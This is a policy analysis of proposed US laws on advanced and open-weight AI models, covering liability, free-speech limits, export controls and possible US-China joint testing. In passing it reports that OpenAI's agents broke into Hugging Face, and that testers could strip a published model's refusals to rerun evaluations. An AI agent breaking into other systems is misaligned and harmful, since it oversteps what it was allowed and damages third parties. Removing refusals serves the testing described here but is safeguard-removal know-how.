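Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model, open or closed, to come with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

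Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers would have to deal with a regulator that could block a model even though it had failed no fixed standard. Officials could wait for evidence from actual use before acting on a closed model, but they would have to block an open-weight model before publication, because the power would lose most of its value afterward.

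Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Before release is the right time to review an open-weight model, but advance approval is less clearly necessary for a closed one. Requiring approval also puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, who has to wait while officials decide, and a cautious regulator might never approve open weights.

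The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see models that a developer never intends to release. Review before release misses such models, and OpenAI's agents were running on one when they broke into Hugging Face. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A closed developer can at least watch for such actions, but an open-weight releaser would be liable for copies it can't see and changes other people made, unless Congress limited the rule to the model as published.

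Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the time lag between closed and open-weight models in hacking ability holds, open-weight models will surpass today's best closed models at hacking well before then.

### What law can reach after publication

MacCarthy, who would ban models that fail a safety review, argues that attackers must either get the weights from a library such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. The journalist Tony Peng objects that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some criminals still get them, and that a ban would push dangerous models into the same unattractive parts of the internet.

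Both are partly right, because they have different users in mind. If Hugging Face removes a model, casual users and ordinary businesses will mostly choose another. Someone determined to get the model can still find it through a friend or a foreign library such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Compressed to half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, or about 31 hours of downloading at 100 megabits per second. That would inconvenience a criminal group but not stop it. MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach offshore servers and looks to international cooperation for a solution.

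Cloud companies can do more than model libraries because they deal with the user for as long as the model is running. A company that sells access to a model it hosts knows which model it is offering and can withdraw it within a day. A company that only rents out processors often can't see what its customers run on them. A law could require it to check customers' identities and act on warnings, but couldn't make it spot every banned model.

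Business users are the easiest for regulators to reach and the least likely to be dangerous. A rule against using unreviewed models would reduce accidents, such as an AI agent damaging another company's systems, but not deliberate attacks. The EU has a less drastic way to reach businesses. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its release, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product for the European market as the model's provider. That company, which is within reach of European law, takes on the provider's duties instead of the developer.

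Restricting chips is a weak way to control a model that already exists. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre processor, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten could barely hold the compressed Kimi K3, and a few more would provide working space. Export controls can stop a foreign company from openly buying 10,000 processors, but a dozen are much easier to smuggle or rent. The controls affect training more, because it takes far more chips for months at a time, so they can delay the next model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that such controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

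Chip controls may also encourage open releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Chinese start-ups with too few chips struggle to serve users while training their next model. If they publish the weights, other companies can serve the users for them. A policy meant to slow Chinese developers could therefore make them more likely to give up control of their models.

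### Free speech

Requiring approval before model weights are published raises a further legal difficulty in the United States that it doesn't raise in Europe. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are most hostile to prior restraint, where someone needs the government's permission before speaking. If weights are speech, an approval requirement looks very much like prior restraint.

Legal writers disagree about whether weights are speech. An essay in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that language models have a claim to count as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. Rules about them would then face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The essay concedes the point is contestable. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*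 called critics' similar objection to SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, "quite weak". Bernstein's case over encryption code did not settle the question.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes avoiding the disagreement over whether weights are speech by building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, to go to court to keep a film off the screen, and to carry the burden of proof there. A model regulator could work the same way, with a short deadline and a judge's approval for any lasting ban. However, a regulator who needed longer to test a model might have to allow its release. That risk would be tolerable for a closed model, because the regulator could return to court with new evidence, but the first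 decision on open weights would be close to final.

Court rulings so far offer little guidance. xAI sued in July to block a Minnesota law against AI tools that undress people in images, arguing that the law restricts speech. The law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge refused a preliminary injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. The case concerns what a system produces, so even a clear ruling might not settle whether a government can restrict the weights themselves.

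Laws that require disclosure, such as SB 53, are probably easier to defend in court than approval requirements. They face a different objection, that the state is forcing a company to speak, but courts are usually more tolerant of rules that require businesses to state facts about their products.

Regulation faces constraints besides free speech. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. In 2024, for example, the Court ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so the government can't count on judges to accept a creative reading of an old export law. A clear new statute would solve that problem but not the free speech one.

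### Could China join common testing?

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so any system that covers only Western developers misses much of the risk. China's rules are binding. Özcan and colleagues note that its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on dangerous abilities. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, but it has evidently judged the risks acceptable so far.

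Webster sees several reasons for that judgement. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and business, and they undercut expensive American rivals. Officials are probably not very worried about dissidents, because anyone trying to reach many people online in China must pass through identity checks and surveillance. They may also think they have time. If Chinese models trail American ones by about six months, the Americans should meet any new danger first, and Beijing can block the next release.

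That plan works only if the danger appears during those six months. If a model causes a disaster after a year, open-weight equivalents would already exist. Webster thinks a serious cyberattack traced to a Chinese model, or a demonstration that a model can help make a new pathogen, might change Beijing's mind, though officials could respond with safeguards or filtered training data and still allow open releases.

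Chinese policy on open weights is less settled than it looks. In July, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and openness, which many observers took as an endorsement of open weights. In the same speech, he called for security, controllability and better measures against loss of control. Companies also make their own choices about what to release. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 closed, then published the weights of the top Qwen 3.8 models. In November it launched Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

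Chinese companies have joined voluntary schemes before. Freshfields considered it particularly significant that both Chinese and American companies signed the Seoul commitments. But when researchers scored the policies of twelve companies in 2025, none of the companies was Chinese. Z.AI has since helped write a risk framework for open weights, so some Chinese developers are at least willing to discuss common thresholds.

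MacCarthy believes the two governments could cooperate where they share a clear, narrow and technical interest, and notes that they already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres. Their talks on AI safety were due to begin in September. Biology looks like a better place to start than hacking, because neither country gains from a pandemic, while both use cyberattacks against each other. The American benchmark could not serve as the common test, because it is classified and covers only hacking.

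In a more plausible arrangement, the United States and China would each test their own developers' models on agreed biology tasks and share the results with the other before release. Each would normally struggle to verify the other's reports, since neither would let the other inspect its companies' servers. Open weights make this easier because once a Chinese developer publishes a model, American testers can download it, remove the refusals and repeat the tests. They would discover a false report too late to prevent that release, but the prospect of discovery would make lying about the next one riskier. China could not check closed American models this way, so the United States would have to offer some other proof.
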